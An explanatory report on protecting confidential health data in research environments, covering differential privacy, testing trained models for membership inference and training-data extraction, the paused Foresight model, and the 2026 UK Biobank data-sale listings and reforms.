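Differential privacy replaces the checker's judgement with a mathematical limit. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. A method M for producing results satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

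The usual method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise must be 1/ε, and in this case that scale is 2. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. About 95% of the time, the published count will be within 6 of the true count.

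The count of 52 patients would be 51 without the villager. A published figure of 50 is only 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 51 as it is if the true count is 52. If a neighbour previously thought it equally likely that the villager took the drug or did not, no published value could make them more than about 62% sure either way, even if they know about every other patient in the county. Differencing also becomes much less useful. If the epidemiologist publishes both counts with separate noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4, which is much larger than the true difference of 1.

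The noise gives less protection if a user can repeat a query. If a user could ask for the same count 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and rounding it would usually give the exact count. Storing the first answer and reusing it would prevent this, but the user could ask slightly different questions instead.

The mathematics accounts for this by adding up the values of ε. Two counts at 0.5 add up to 1, and 100 counts add up to 50, which makes the guarantee worthless. A data holder therefore sets a limit on the total in advance, called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, it could answer two questions at 0.5, or ten at 0.1 with five times as much noise in each answer. Once the budget is used up, the data holder has to stop answering or accept weaker protection.

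A busy research environment would use up a budget quickly. OpenSAFELY's 447 requests contained more than 1,000 files, and many of its studies draw on the same patients. Splitting a budget of 1 equally among 1,000 counts that could each include the same patient would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 to each count. That noise would barely affect a count of two million but would make a count of 52 meaningless. More refined ways of adding up the privacy loss would reduce the noise considerably, but its standard deviation would still be larger than 52.

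Someone would also have to divide the privacy budget between projects without knowing which future study would need it most. Researchers often look at hundreds of intermediate results before choosing what to publish, and adding noise is more complicated for many of their statistical methods than it is for a count. Checkers can assess most of these results without reducing what the next project can release. But unlike a privacy budget, they cannot limit what all the released tables reveal together.

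For these reasons, most research environments still rely on checkers. SACRO's developers plan to offer differential privacy as an option for tables and statistical models, alongside hiding and rounding figures. A person would still make the final decision.

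## Releasing AI models trained on confidential data

Suppose the epidemiologist uses hospital records to train a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month. She asks to take the model out of the environment so that hospitals can use it. The checkers can judge a table because each figure describes a group of patients they can count. A model's weights work only in combination, so a checker can't read a single weight as a statistic about a group. Even a small model of medical histories can have 50 million weights, and the largest AI models have many billions.

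Reel, Cole and Jefferson, who worked on GRAIMATTER, a British project on this problem, say that a person cannot tell by looking at a model whether it could reveal confidential data. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the records. A model with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of individual patients as well as the general pattern, and someone who has the model may be able to recover some of those details. A few simpler kinds of model contain the records themselves. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by finding the most similar past patients, so its file has to include their data.

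Data holders were slow to prepare for releasing trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments* (2021) reports interviews with 14 British and six foreign or international TREs. It found that they lacked mature processes for checking models and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

### What an attacker could learn

Membership inference is an attack that estimates whether a particular record was used to train a model. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker who knows a former colleague's medical details can enter them and see how confident the prediction is. The harm depends on who was in the training data. Finding out that the colleague was included would reveal a diagnosis if the epidemiologist used only patients from an HIV clinic, but very little if she used almost everyone in England.

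In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to infer the rest. This is harder to recognise as a leak, because a good model also makes accurate predictions about people who were not in the training data. If a model predicts depression in a patient who takes antidepressants, it may only be applying a general pattern. Researchers therefore compare the model's accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on similar patients who were left out. Only a difference between the two is evidence that the model has retained information about individuals.

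Extraction goes further by making the model reproduce its training data. An attacker might type the opening words of a doctor's letter and let the model continue. If the model has memorised the letter, the continuation could include the patient's name and address.

### How to score an attack

To test a model, staff run an attack on people whose status they already know. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of other people whom it flags by mistake. Suppose staff try two attacks on the readmission model, each time using 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 others:

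| | Flagged, in training data | Flagged, not in training data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 550 | 450 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Attack B | 100 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 55% |

The two attacks have the same overall accuracy, but attack B is much more dangerous. When attack A flags someone, there is a 55% chance that the person was in the training data, barely better than chance, compared with 99% for attack B. Attack B misses most people but almost certainly exposes 100 patients, and a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would overlook the danger to them.

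The 99% also depends on half the people in the test having been in the training data. If an attacker tried attack B on 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 were in the data, it would flag 100 of those 1,000 and about 99 of the others, so about half of its flags would be wrong. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that someone is in the data learns more from the same attack than one who is searching at random.

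*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi et al., 2026) applied this kind of comparison to models trained on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. The models treat a medical history as a sequence of coded events and predict what comes next. In one test, the researchers gave a model up to 400 codes from a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. With the longer prompts, later versions of the model did better on training patients than on others, but only by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

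They then tried to obtain a diagnosis of depression. They chose 300 training patients and 300 others who had the diagnosis, and prompted the model with just enough of each history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. The best version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. Identifying a patient in this way did not help reveal the diagnosis. But the prompts were short, and many of the diagnoses came late in the patient's history, possibly beyond the point where the model stopped generating text.

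The last test used random labels, which medical knowledge cannot help predict. Stibbe and colleagues added a label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. Only a model that had retained something about a particular patient could predict that patient's label better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored at most 0.549 on training patients and about 0.5 on the others. A model they deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1, so the test can detect strong memorisation. The main model's memorisation was weak on average, but an average can hide a few badly exposed patients, as it did in attack B.

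### From GRAIMATTER to RELEASE-AI

GRAIMATTER was the first of four British efforts to give TREs a way of handling models. Emily Jefferson of the University of Dundee led the project, which received £315,488 in funding, according to DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER*. In eight months, the team evaluated tools for detecting personal data in models and held five workshops with the public. According to Reel and colleagues, the team had to run many experiments because very little earlier research on these risks dealt with TREs.

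The team published its recommendations in 2022, along with a *GRAIMATTER Public Summary* (Ritchie, Beggs and colleagues, 2022) for general readers. Under these recommendations, the epidemiologist would tell the bodies that approve her project what kind of model she plans to train and how she will limit the risk. She would then use versions of the training software that restrict her to safer settings. When she finished, TRE staff would test the model by attacking it as an outsider might. Researchers, staff and members of the approval boards would all take new training courses. The team also accepted that some models might not be safe to release.

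*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, software for carrying out these checks. Part of it can warn researchers about risky settings before they train a model. For example, a decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into smaller and smaller groups, and the researcher sets the minimum group size. If she allows groups of one, the tree can store a single patient's outcome. A warning before training can save her from spending time and money on a model that staff would probably reject.

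After training, the software simulates attacks. One of them, a likelihood-ratio test, generally works like this:

1. Staff choose a patient and train many copies of the model, half of them with that patient's record and half without.
2. They note how confident each copy is about the patient's true outcome. This gives one range of values for copies trained on the patient and another for the rest.
3. They check the real model's confidence and calculate how much better it fits the first range than the second. The better it fits the first, the more likely it is that the patient was in the training data.
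4. They repeat this for many patients, some from the training data and some not, and work out the true and false positive rates.

The test is practical for a model that trains in a minute, but could be impractical for one that takes weeks on specialised processors. It also covers only the attacks that staff know how to run. The paper argues that TREs need to estimate an upper limit on future risk, because attacks are improving quickly. Staff can get closer to that limit by giving the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, but they cannot recall a released model if someone later invents a better attack.

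A team from the secure data platforms at Swansea University, SAIL and Dementias Platform UK, developed a risk assessment for deciding whether to consider a model for release. In *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) describe workshops and questionnaires in which researchers, data owners and members of the public identified risks and possible safeguards. The platform's data portal now uses the assessment. The team also built a way to host models inside the secure system, so that outsiders can test a model or train it further without seeing the records. Hotchkiss and colleagues report encouraging early feedback, which suggests that people find the process workable but does not show how many risky models it would catch.

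*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest framework, RELEASE-AI. It sets out 28 statements across six phases of a project: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each statement is assigned to a role, such as the researcher or the TRE operator, and marked as something that person must, should or could do. These levels show a small TRE what to do first if it cannot do everything.

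RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A model trained on routine blood pressure readings would presumably need lighter checks than one trained on psychiatric notes. The tiers let a TRE reserve its most demanding tests for the models that need them, but staff still have to estimate how likely an attack is. Crespi-Boixader and colleagues offer the framework as guidance and do not report a trial comparing its decisions with the results of real attacks.

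### What to do with a risky model

If the readmission model fails its tests, the simplest response is to keep it in the environment and let no one outside use it. This has almost no downside for the data holder, but hospitals lose a tool that might have helped patients. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists cannot reproduce a study's results if the model never leaves the environment.

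medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, thinks that researchers should take out what they have learned and leave the model behind. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the example is a trial which found that a particular drug helped certain patients. Doctors could act on that finding without a copy of anyone's model, and other researchers could check it. This is a good answer when the purpose is to discover something. It does not help the epidemiologist, whose model is useful only if it can make a prediction about each new patient. She could instead try a simple regression with a dozen coefficients, which checkers already know how to assess, but it might predict less accurately.

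Her second option is to retrain the model with differential privacy. At each training step, the software caps the influence of each patient's record and adds random noise. This also limits membership inference. Under the definition given earlier, the true positive rate of any attack can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, though the usual training methods add a small allowance to that limit. With ε = 0.5, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of people outside the training data could correctly flag only about 0.165% of those in it, compared with 10% for attack B. With ε = 8, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the guarantee would no longer rule out attack B.

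The noise makes the model less accurate. Predictions about rare diseases and small groups tend to suffer most, because the model has few examples to learn from. A researcher who wants to keep those predictions may choose a larger ε, which weakens the protection for everyone. She also has to pay for the extra training, and may need several attempts to find a tolerable balance between accuracy and privacy.

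The third option is to keep the model inside the research environment and let approved users send it questions. A hospital would submit a patient's details and receive a prediction. The data holder could record every query, limit how many each user sends, and shut the service down if someone discovered a new attack. But it would have to pay for computers and staff for as long as hospitals used the service, and a breakdown could interrupt patients' care. Each hospital would also have to send its own patients' details into the system.

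Keeping the weights secret does not prevent every attack. Stibbe and colleagues needed only the model's output for their first two tests. The operator can make attacks harder by returning only "high risk" or "low risk" instead of an exact probability, but a doctor deciding whom to visit first might want the probability.

A small model that passes its tests is probably worth releasing, since running a permanent query service for it would cost more than the remaining risk justifies. Such a service is easier to justify for a model trained on a whole country's records, because one undetected flaw could expose far more people and many hospitals could share the cost.

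### Foresight

Foresight is one such national model. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment to predict the next events in a patient's medical history. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. The project gave the environment its first cluster of graphics processors, according to *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the researchers.

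The team did not plan to release the model. NHS England says the data and the trained model stay in the environment at all times. *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides by the researchers, adds that the model's predictions must stay there too, under the same data sharing agreement.

The approval was for research on COVID-19. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, gives the project's title as "Foresight: a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". The public summary explains that the pandemic had created a need to identify vulnerable people who should be first to get help, such as vaccination. The researchers' slides also say the data was available only for research related to COVID-19.

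Family doctors objected to the use of their patients' records. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England questioning whether the project was lawful. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that nobody had told the committee that researchers were training an AI model on records collected for COVID-19 research. Family doctors, as data controllers, are legally responsible for how their patients' records are used. The college's chair said in an RCGP statement (2025) that they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its agreed purpose. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office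 (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator.

By early June 2025, NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. The doctors' complaint was about purpose and permission, and they did not claim that the model had leaked anything. Neither keeping the model inside the environment nor using differential privacy could resolve that complaint, because neither affects whether researchers had permission to use the records.

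Whether the project stayed within its approval is still in dispute. A model that predicts thousands of kinds of medical event could serve research on COVID-19, since the infection affects many parts of the body, but it could also serve almost any other medical purpose. NHS England's case study says the team hoped to extend the work beyond COVID-19. That was a plan for the future, but it helps explain why doctors doubted the pandemic was the main reason for building the model.

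In July 2025, medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO about HDR UK, whose data science centre had arranged the researchers' access. The outcome is known mainly from medConfidential itself. According to its *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account of the project, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, so medConfidential's account is hard to verify.

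The researchers published a preprint about the model in August 2026. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure how well the predictions matched what happened to patients. They had not yet asked to take any of those measurements out of the environment when NHS England paused their access. medConfidential asks how the project's supporters could have praised its benefits in May 2025 if nobody outside had seen checked results. NHS England's case study refers mostly to "potential" benefits, which does not require finished results, but the public still has no measurements to judge them by.

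NHS England described the project as "currently paused" on a page last edited in July 2025, and medConfidential wrote in 2026 that the team had still not submitted it for new approval. The directions of February 2026 opened family doctors' pandemic records to some other research, but only to studies whose participants have consented. Foresight does not qualify because its researchers did not ask the 57 million patients for consent.

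## The security record and the UK Biobank failure of 2026

Data holders publish much more about the use of their environments than about their misuse. The UK's count of more than 6,400 accredited researchers and the American portal's count of 1,191 applications both come from official bodies that help run the schemes. The counts are hard to compare because the British figure covers approved researchers, while the American one includes rejected applications.

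UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers. It has its own approval process and has served more than three times as many researchers as the British scheme has accredited. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports more than 22,000 users in 60 countries and over 18,000 peer-reviewed papers. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) credits the study with discovering genes that affect the risk of heart disease and cancer, and with finding new ways to predict dementia. The number of papers is good evidence that scientists found the data useful, though it doesn't measure how many patients have benefited.

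The record on breaches is much thinner. The UK accreditation panel backed standard incident reports only from December 2025, so a total for earlier years would depend on what each operator chose to call an incident. That choice can change the total completely. In March 2026 UK Biobank's chief executive told participants that there had been no "hack or data breach", but also that the charity had been finding participants' records on public websites since 2022 (Collins, 2026, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*). Collins was distinguishing attacks on the charity's own systems from mistakes by researchers who had received the data legitimately, so a count of breaches under his definition would have been zero.

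### Why few known re-identifications is weak evidence

UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which someone re-identified a participant without that participant's help. Its Oversight Committee's report, published after the April failure, expresses this as fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years (UK Biobank, 2026). The figure covers only cases that reached the charity, so it is not a measured rate of re-identification.

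Most re-identifications would probably never come to light. Someone who matches a record to a neighbour can do it on their own computer, where the data holder keeps no logs, and has good reason to stay quiet afterwards. The neighbour may never find out. If each re-identification had a one in 20 chance of coming to light, independently of the others, the chance that ten would all stay hidden would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so a count of zero known cases could mean that there were none or that there were several.

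People can also misuse records without identifying anyone. The committee describes researchers who used the data for unapproved purposes and others who never confirmed that they had deleted it. A participant who agreed to health research might object to either, even if nobody learned her name.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or companies, could use their data for health research in the public interest. When the charity opened access in 2012, it let approved researchers download de-identified records to their own computers. The researchers' institutions signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, which required them to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years.

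UK Biobank at first gave each project only the data it needed to answer a stated question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, the charity began supplying broader datasets for exploratory work. This gave researchers some of the freedom that Humpherson later wanted for users of official statistics, but it also put more information about each participant on outside computers.

UK Biobank built its secure platform mainly because its next dataset, the complete genome sequences of all its participants, would fill millions of gigabytes and was too large to send out. Wellcome, a research charity, provided £20 million for the platform, and an American software company supplied it. The platform runs on cloud computers in the UK and opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. They could analyse whole genomes only there, but could still download most other data.

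In 2024 UK Biobank adopted a "platform-by-default" policy, which required new projects to use the platform, with a few exceptions. By the end of August engineers had marked all files from the charity as non-downloadable, but researchers on more than 4,000 projects had already received downloads. About 3,000 of those projects were still running and could keep their copies until their contracts ended. About 1,200 were still running in April 2026, and the last is due to finish in April 2027.

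The new block did not apply to files that researchers made themselves. They needed to export tables, graphs and statistics for their papers, and the platform let them do so without any check for participants' records.

UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until it could check what left it. It did not apply that condition to the hospital diagnoses and other data already there. Work on the specification for an automated checking system began in March 2025, and UK Biobank started looking for a supplier in February 2026, about 18 months after it blocked downloads of its own files.

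medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) observed that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE but seemed not to check outputs, and that nobody independent had assessed whether its arrangements satisfied the Five Safes.

### Participants' records in published code

The first public failures came from carelessness. Journals often require researchers to publish the computer code behind their results so that others can check it, and some UK Biobank users posted participants' data along with their code on sites such as GitHub. The charity found the first case in 2022 and had the researcher remove the data. According to UK Biobank's account of its data security, the problem grew during 2025 as more journals encouraged authors to share code.

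UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches of code websites. It also suspended a major American university because one of its researchers had not taken enough care. These measures could shorten the time a file stayed public, but they could not recover copies other people had already made.

On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported on the exposed data. A participant had given the newspaper details about her health, which it matched to UK Biobank data. Collins argued that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had supplied the details herself. He told participants that he saw no cause for concern.

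medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) replied that everyone has met people who know something about their health. This is the same disagreement that followed the Australian release of 2016, about whether to measure the risk from strangers or from acquaintances. The Guardian's test involved one willing person, so it can't show how many others someone could find. It does show that removing names was not enough to protect her from anyone who knew those facts.

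The Oversight Committee traced the problem to the number of copies of the data outside UK Biobank's control. Before August 2024, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data. About 700 had not confirmed deletion after their contracts expired, and about 200 had exemptions from the download ban. The committee's solution was to get rid of the copies, because researchers can't accidentally post records to GitHub if they have none on their own computers.

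### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings of possible concern from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records about individual participants.

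The listing that prompted the email advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots, which it traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The researcher in charge there said that a postgraduate student, who was not registered on the project, had used a colleague's log-in, exported the data and offered it for sale.

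A security company working for UK Biobank obtained a sample from another listing. The sample contained some health outcomes, and the charity matched it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The committee does not say whether the account owner in either case lent the account willingly.

The remaining listing offered computer code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of the codes that replace participants' names. UK Biobank traced those codes to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing team contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, it matched a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how codes from the Beijing project got into the advertisement.

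On 25 April, another anonymous report accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively match the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

UK Biobank believes that, for all three sale listings, someone altered the records and then exported them from the platform. The download block covered the files UK Biobank had supplied, but a user could open one, change it and save the result as a new file. The platform treated the new file as the user's own analysis, even if it still contained a row for every participant.

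The committee warns that much of this account depends on what the hospitals and their lead researchers said, and that UK Biobank had little opportunity to check it independently. It does not know the sellers' standing or motives, or who stood to gain. UK Biobank had obtained archived platform logs going back to mid-2024, but was still reviewing them and warned that they might be incomplete. The Second Xiangya hospital said that the student had used the platform, but its project also held data downloaded in earlier years, so a copy on the hospital's own computers was another possible source. The logs could help to settle which source was used.

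The investigation was not fully independent of the organisation either. The Oversight Committee's chair already led UK Biobank's committees on audit and information governance, and the other members also sat on UK Biobank committees. The Oversight Committee's secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. An outside risk expert, unnamed in the report, contributed a separate assessment. The committee published unwelcome findings, including that the board and the participants heard about the problem too late, but its report is best read as a detailed internal review.

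### Which of the Five Safes failed

UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes. Sorting its controls under those headings shows how much it relied on researchers keeping their promises:

| Heading | On paper | In software | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approval for health research in the public interest; annual reports | Separate workspace for each project | The records came from approved projects |
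| People | Background checks, registration and training | Individual accounts | Failed in at least two cases, where unregistered people used colleagues' accounts |
| Settings | Contract requiring security and forbidding sharing | Block on downloading supplied files; alerts about suspicious activity | Failed, because altered files got past the block |
| Data | Rules for removing identifying details | Records supplied without names, addresses or exact birth dates | The identifiers stayed out, but detailed health data remained |
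| Outputs | Review of publications; guidance on small numbers | No check on exported files | Failed, because nothing stopped participants' records from leaving |

The charity could use project checks to judge whether a hospital had proposed suitable research, but not to predict what a student there might do with a colleague's password. Staff also compared published papers with the approved applications and looked for unregistered authors. That could expose a researcher who had strayed from the agreed subject and published the work, but not someone who sold a file and had no reason to publish.

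Vetting had the same limit. UK Biobank checked both institutions and registered researchers against sanctions lists and confirmed that the researchers belonged to a recognised organisation. The two people whom the hospitals blamed had never been vetted as members of the projects, but their colleagues had, so the account looked legitimate.

UK Biobank's description of "safe settings" refers to a contract with strict security requirements. This made sense when the data went to researchers' computers, but a contract can't stop a transfer. The platform added technical control, and its supplier looked for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but this monitoring happened after the event, when the file might already have left the platform.

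UK Biobank's description of "safe outputs" refers to reviewing researchers' publications. By the time it looked at a paper, the underlying files had been on the researcher's computer for months. In most of the environments described earlier, staff inspect a result before it leaves. UK Biobank told researchers in its guidance to round figures and hide small counts, but researchers applied those rules themselves.

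The measures under "safe data" reduced the harm. UK Biobank withheld names, exact dates of birth and hospital names. It blurred the faces in brain scans by default and gave locations, on request, only as areas such as one-kilometre squares. The participant codes also helped staff trace the leaks. But the records could still cause harm, because researchers needed diagnoses and test results that a person's acquaintances might recognise.

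### The defence and the critics' reply

UK Biobank says in its defence that the records were de-identified, that nobody is known to have bought them, and that the listings came down quickly. On this basis the charity judged that it had contained the incident. Murray told Parliament that, according to the marketplace's operator, nobody had bought data from the three listings.

Xianyu's records can't rule out sales, because a buyer and seller who met on the site could have completed the deal elsewhere. Sellers could advertise there but had to deliver the data some other way, and some listings mentioned an online storage service. Investigators for the charity and one of the hospitals obtained participants' records from sellers, so the sellers were able to supply them. This doesn't prove that anyone else received a copy.

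Removal was quick once the charity knew what to look for. It wrote to the institutions within three days and asked the government for help on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings and set up automated searches for new ones. But UK Biobank's own monitoring had not flagged any of them, and the independent expert concluded that the charity might never have discovered the listings without the tip. Nobody can tell from these events how long the data had been circulating.

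In a debate on 23 April, an MP asked how the charity could be sure that no other copies existed, and whether the Chinese state might have the full dataset (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). UK Biobank had the hospitals' assurances. The authorised researcher at Second Xiangya said that the student had been required to delete the data, and Tongji's lead researcher said that staff had inspected the temporary employee's storage devices. The charity could not check either statement for itself, and inspecting known devices would not find a copy uploaded to somebody else's account.

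The strongest criticism is that UK Biobank lacked standard safeguards before the failure. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from BMJ Group, calls the charity an outlier among British data services because others separate access to the data from the release of results and have independent staff review outputs. Independent review is needed because researchers are not experts in disclosure risk. The comparison is fair, as ONS and OpenSAFELY were both already using two checkers for every output, and the idea was not new when UK Biobank opened its platform in 2021.

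UK Biobank responds that it works on a different scale. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and the charity estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year, the annual total would be £4 million, which is large but not unthinkable compared with the £20 million that Wellcome gave for the platform. The cost explains why the charity wanted an automated system, but not why it let people take out files of any kind while waiting for one.

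Cheaper restrictions were possible, though each had drawbacks. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* mentions a limit on the size of exported files among the measures planned after the incident. Such a limit would have made it harder to remove half a million people's records at once. It would also have blocked some legitimate research, because a study that tests millions of points across the genome can produce a very large results file. Staff could have reviewed those large files by hand and let smaller ones through, but a patient thief might then have exported the records in pieces.

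By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and it had confirmed 158 withdrawals. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals. The low number suggests that most participants still supported the research or had not decided to act, but their staying is not evidence that their records are safe. They had also volunteered for the study, unlike the English patients who opted out of data sharing in 2021.

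### The nine recommendations

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank's board accepted:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Obtain contact details for all participants, and be able to email or write to everyone on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of the charity's systems.
4. Review the whole process for granting access, including monitoring and tougher sanctions.
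5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Have researchers delete the copies they no longer need, and audit a selection of them according to risk.
7. Stop downloads of participants' records by checking outgoing files, first by hand and later automatically.
8. Commission research, with other data holders, into the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

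The first two respond to how the charity handled the news. The full board did not hear about the listings until a week after the tip. Emails to participants began on 28 April, five days after the minister's statement, and the last letters went out on 7 May. Many people therefore learned from the press that someone had offered their data for sale.

Checking outgoing files addresses the most obvious weakness. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change. The committee went further and said that an incident like this should no longer be possible with a checking system in place. That claim is reasonable for a file containing half a million rows, but too confident if it also covers smaller thefts, since a user can photograph a screen or disguise a few details as ordinary results.

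UK Biobank's planned automatic system also appears to have a narrower purpose than the checks described earlier. It would use AI to decide whether a file contains results or may contain participants' records. A table with a count of one is a results file, but it may reveal someone's diagnosis. Unless the system also checks for small counts and differences between tables, it could stop bulk copying and still release that table.

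Trained models would be harder still. The committee warns of a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. It wants the re-identification review to cover this danger and the ability of newer AI systems to match records with information people have posted online.

Deleting old copies may be harder than controlling new ones. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit researchers, but an institution can confirm deletion in good faith and overlook a backup, or lie because it wants to keep the data. The committee calls for removal "as far as possible", which is a realistic aim after 12 years of downloads. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) contends that the data has "all leaked" and that the committee's report fails to tell people so.

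UK Biobank banned the four hospitals named in connection with the sale listings, though it said it might reconsider the ban on the two involved in the unexplained listing. The charity relies on the authorities for any further action. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate enquiry into whether somebody outside UK Biobank had committed a criminal offence, but a British court would have little power over any suspect in China.

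### Government guidance on genomic data

On 2 July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which gives guidance on how organisations should make such data available to approved users. Murray had told Parliament in April that new guidance on controlling data from research studies was coming soon. The July guidance focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The head of the Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research, welcomed it as a step towards greater confidence in how organisations protect this data.

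Genomic data needs special care because it can't be changed after a leak and because a person's genome reveals things about their relatives. UK Biobank considers the practical risk fairly small, since an attacker would need a second genetic sequence already linked to a name. That sequence may be easier to find if the participant has joined a family-history website, and UK Biobank advises participants to be careful about taking part in other large genetic databases.

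The guidance is based on the Five Safes, so its headings are familiar to data holders, but UK Biobank was already using those headings when the records left its platform. The guidance can prevent a similar failure only if organisations turn it into specific controls, such as checking every file before release, and somebody verifies that the controls work.

The charity will undergo a more formal assessment if it seeks accreditation from NHS England as a secure data environment. Under the committee's timetable, the platform should be ready for that assessment by the end of 2027.

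### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and notified 28,582 researchers by email. The shutdown ended analyses that were still running. Researchers reported that it threatened thesis deadlines, delayed funded projects and caused them to miss conference submissions. Most had done nothing wrong, but the charity had no way to let them export results while preventing others from exporting records.

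UK Biobank first expected to reopen in early May. That soon proved unrealistic, and Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September. The charity promised to extend every project and researchers' computing credits by six months. An extension helps a research group with permanent staff more than it helps a student whose funding runs out in the meantime.

Under the September plan, researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not take out results. Manual checking of results would start later in the year, with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. In the committee's more detailed timetable, the automated system is due to be finished between April and June 2027. Before their researchers could return, institutions would also have to complete training and annual reports and confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects.

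The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, but the charity still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. According to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*, more than 20,000 researchers remained locked out. The planned controls included manual output checks, compulsory two-factor authentication, restrictions on data transfers and automatic log-out after 15 minutes without activity. Some researchers would stay barred because they had not removed participants' data from private code repositories.

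These log-in controls should make it harder to use a stolen password or an unattended computer. They would do less to stop a registered researcher from signing in for a colleague, which remains one possible explanation for the borrowed accounts.

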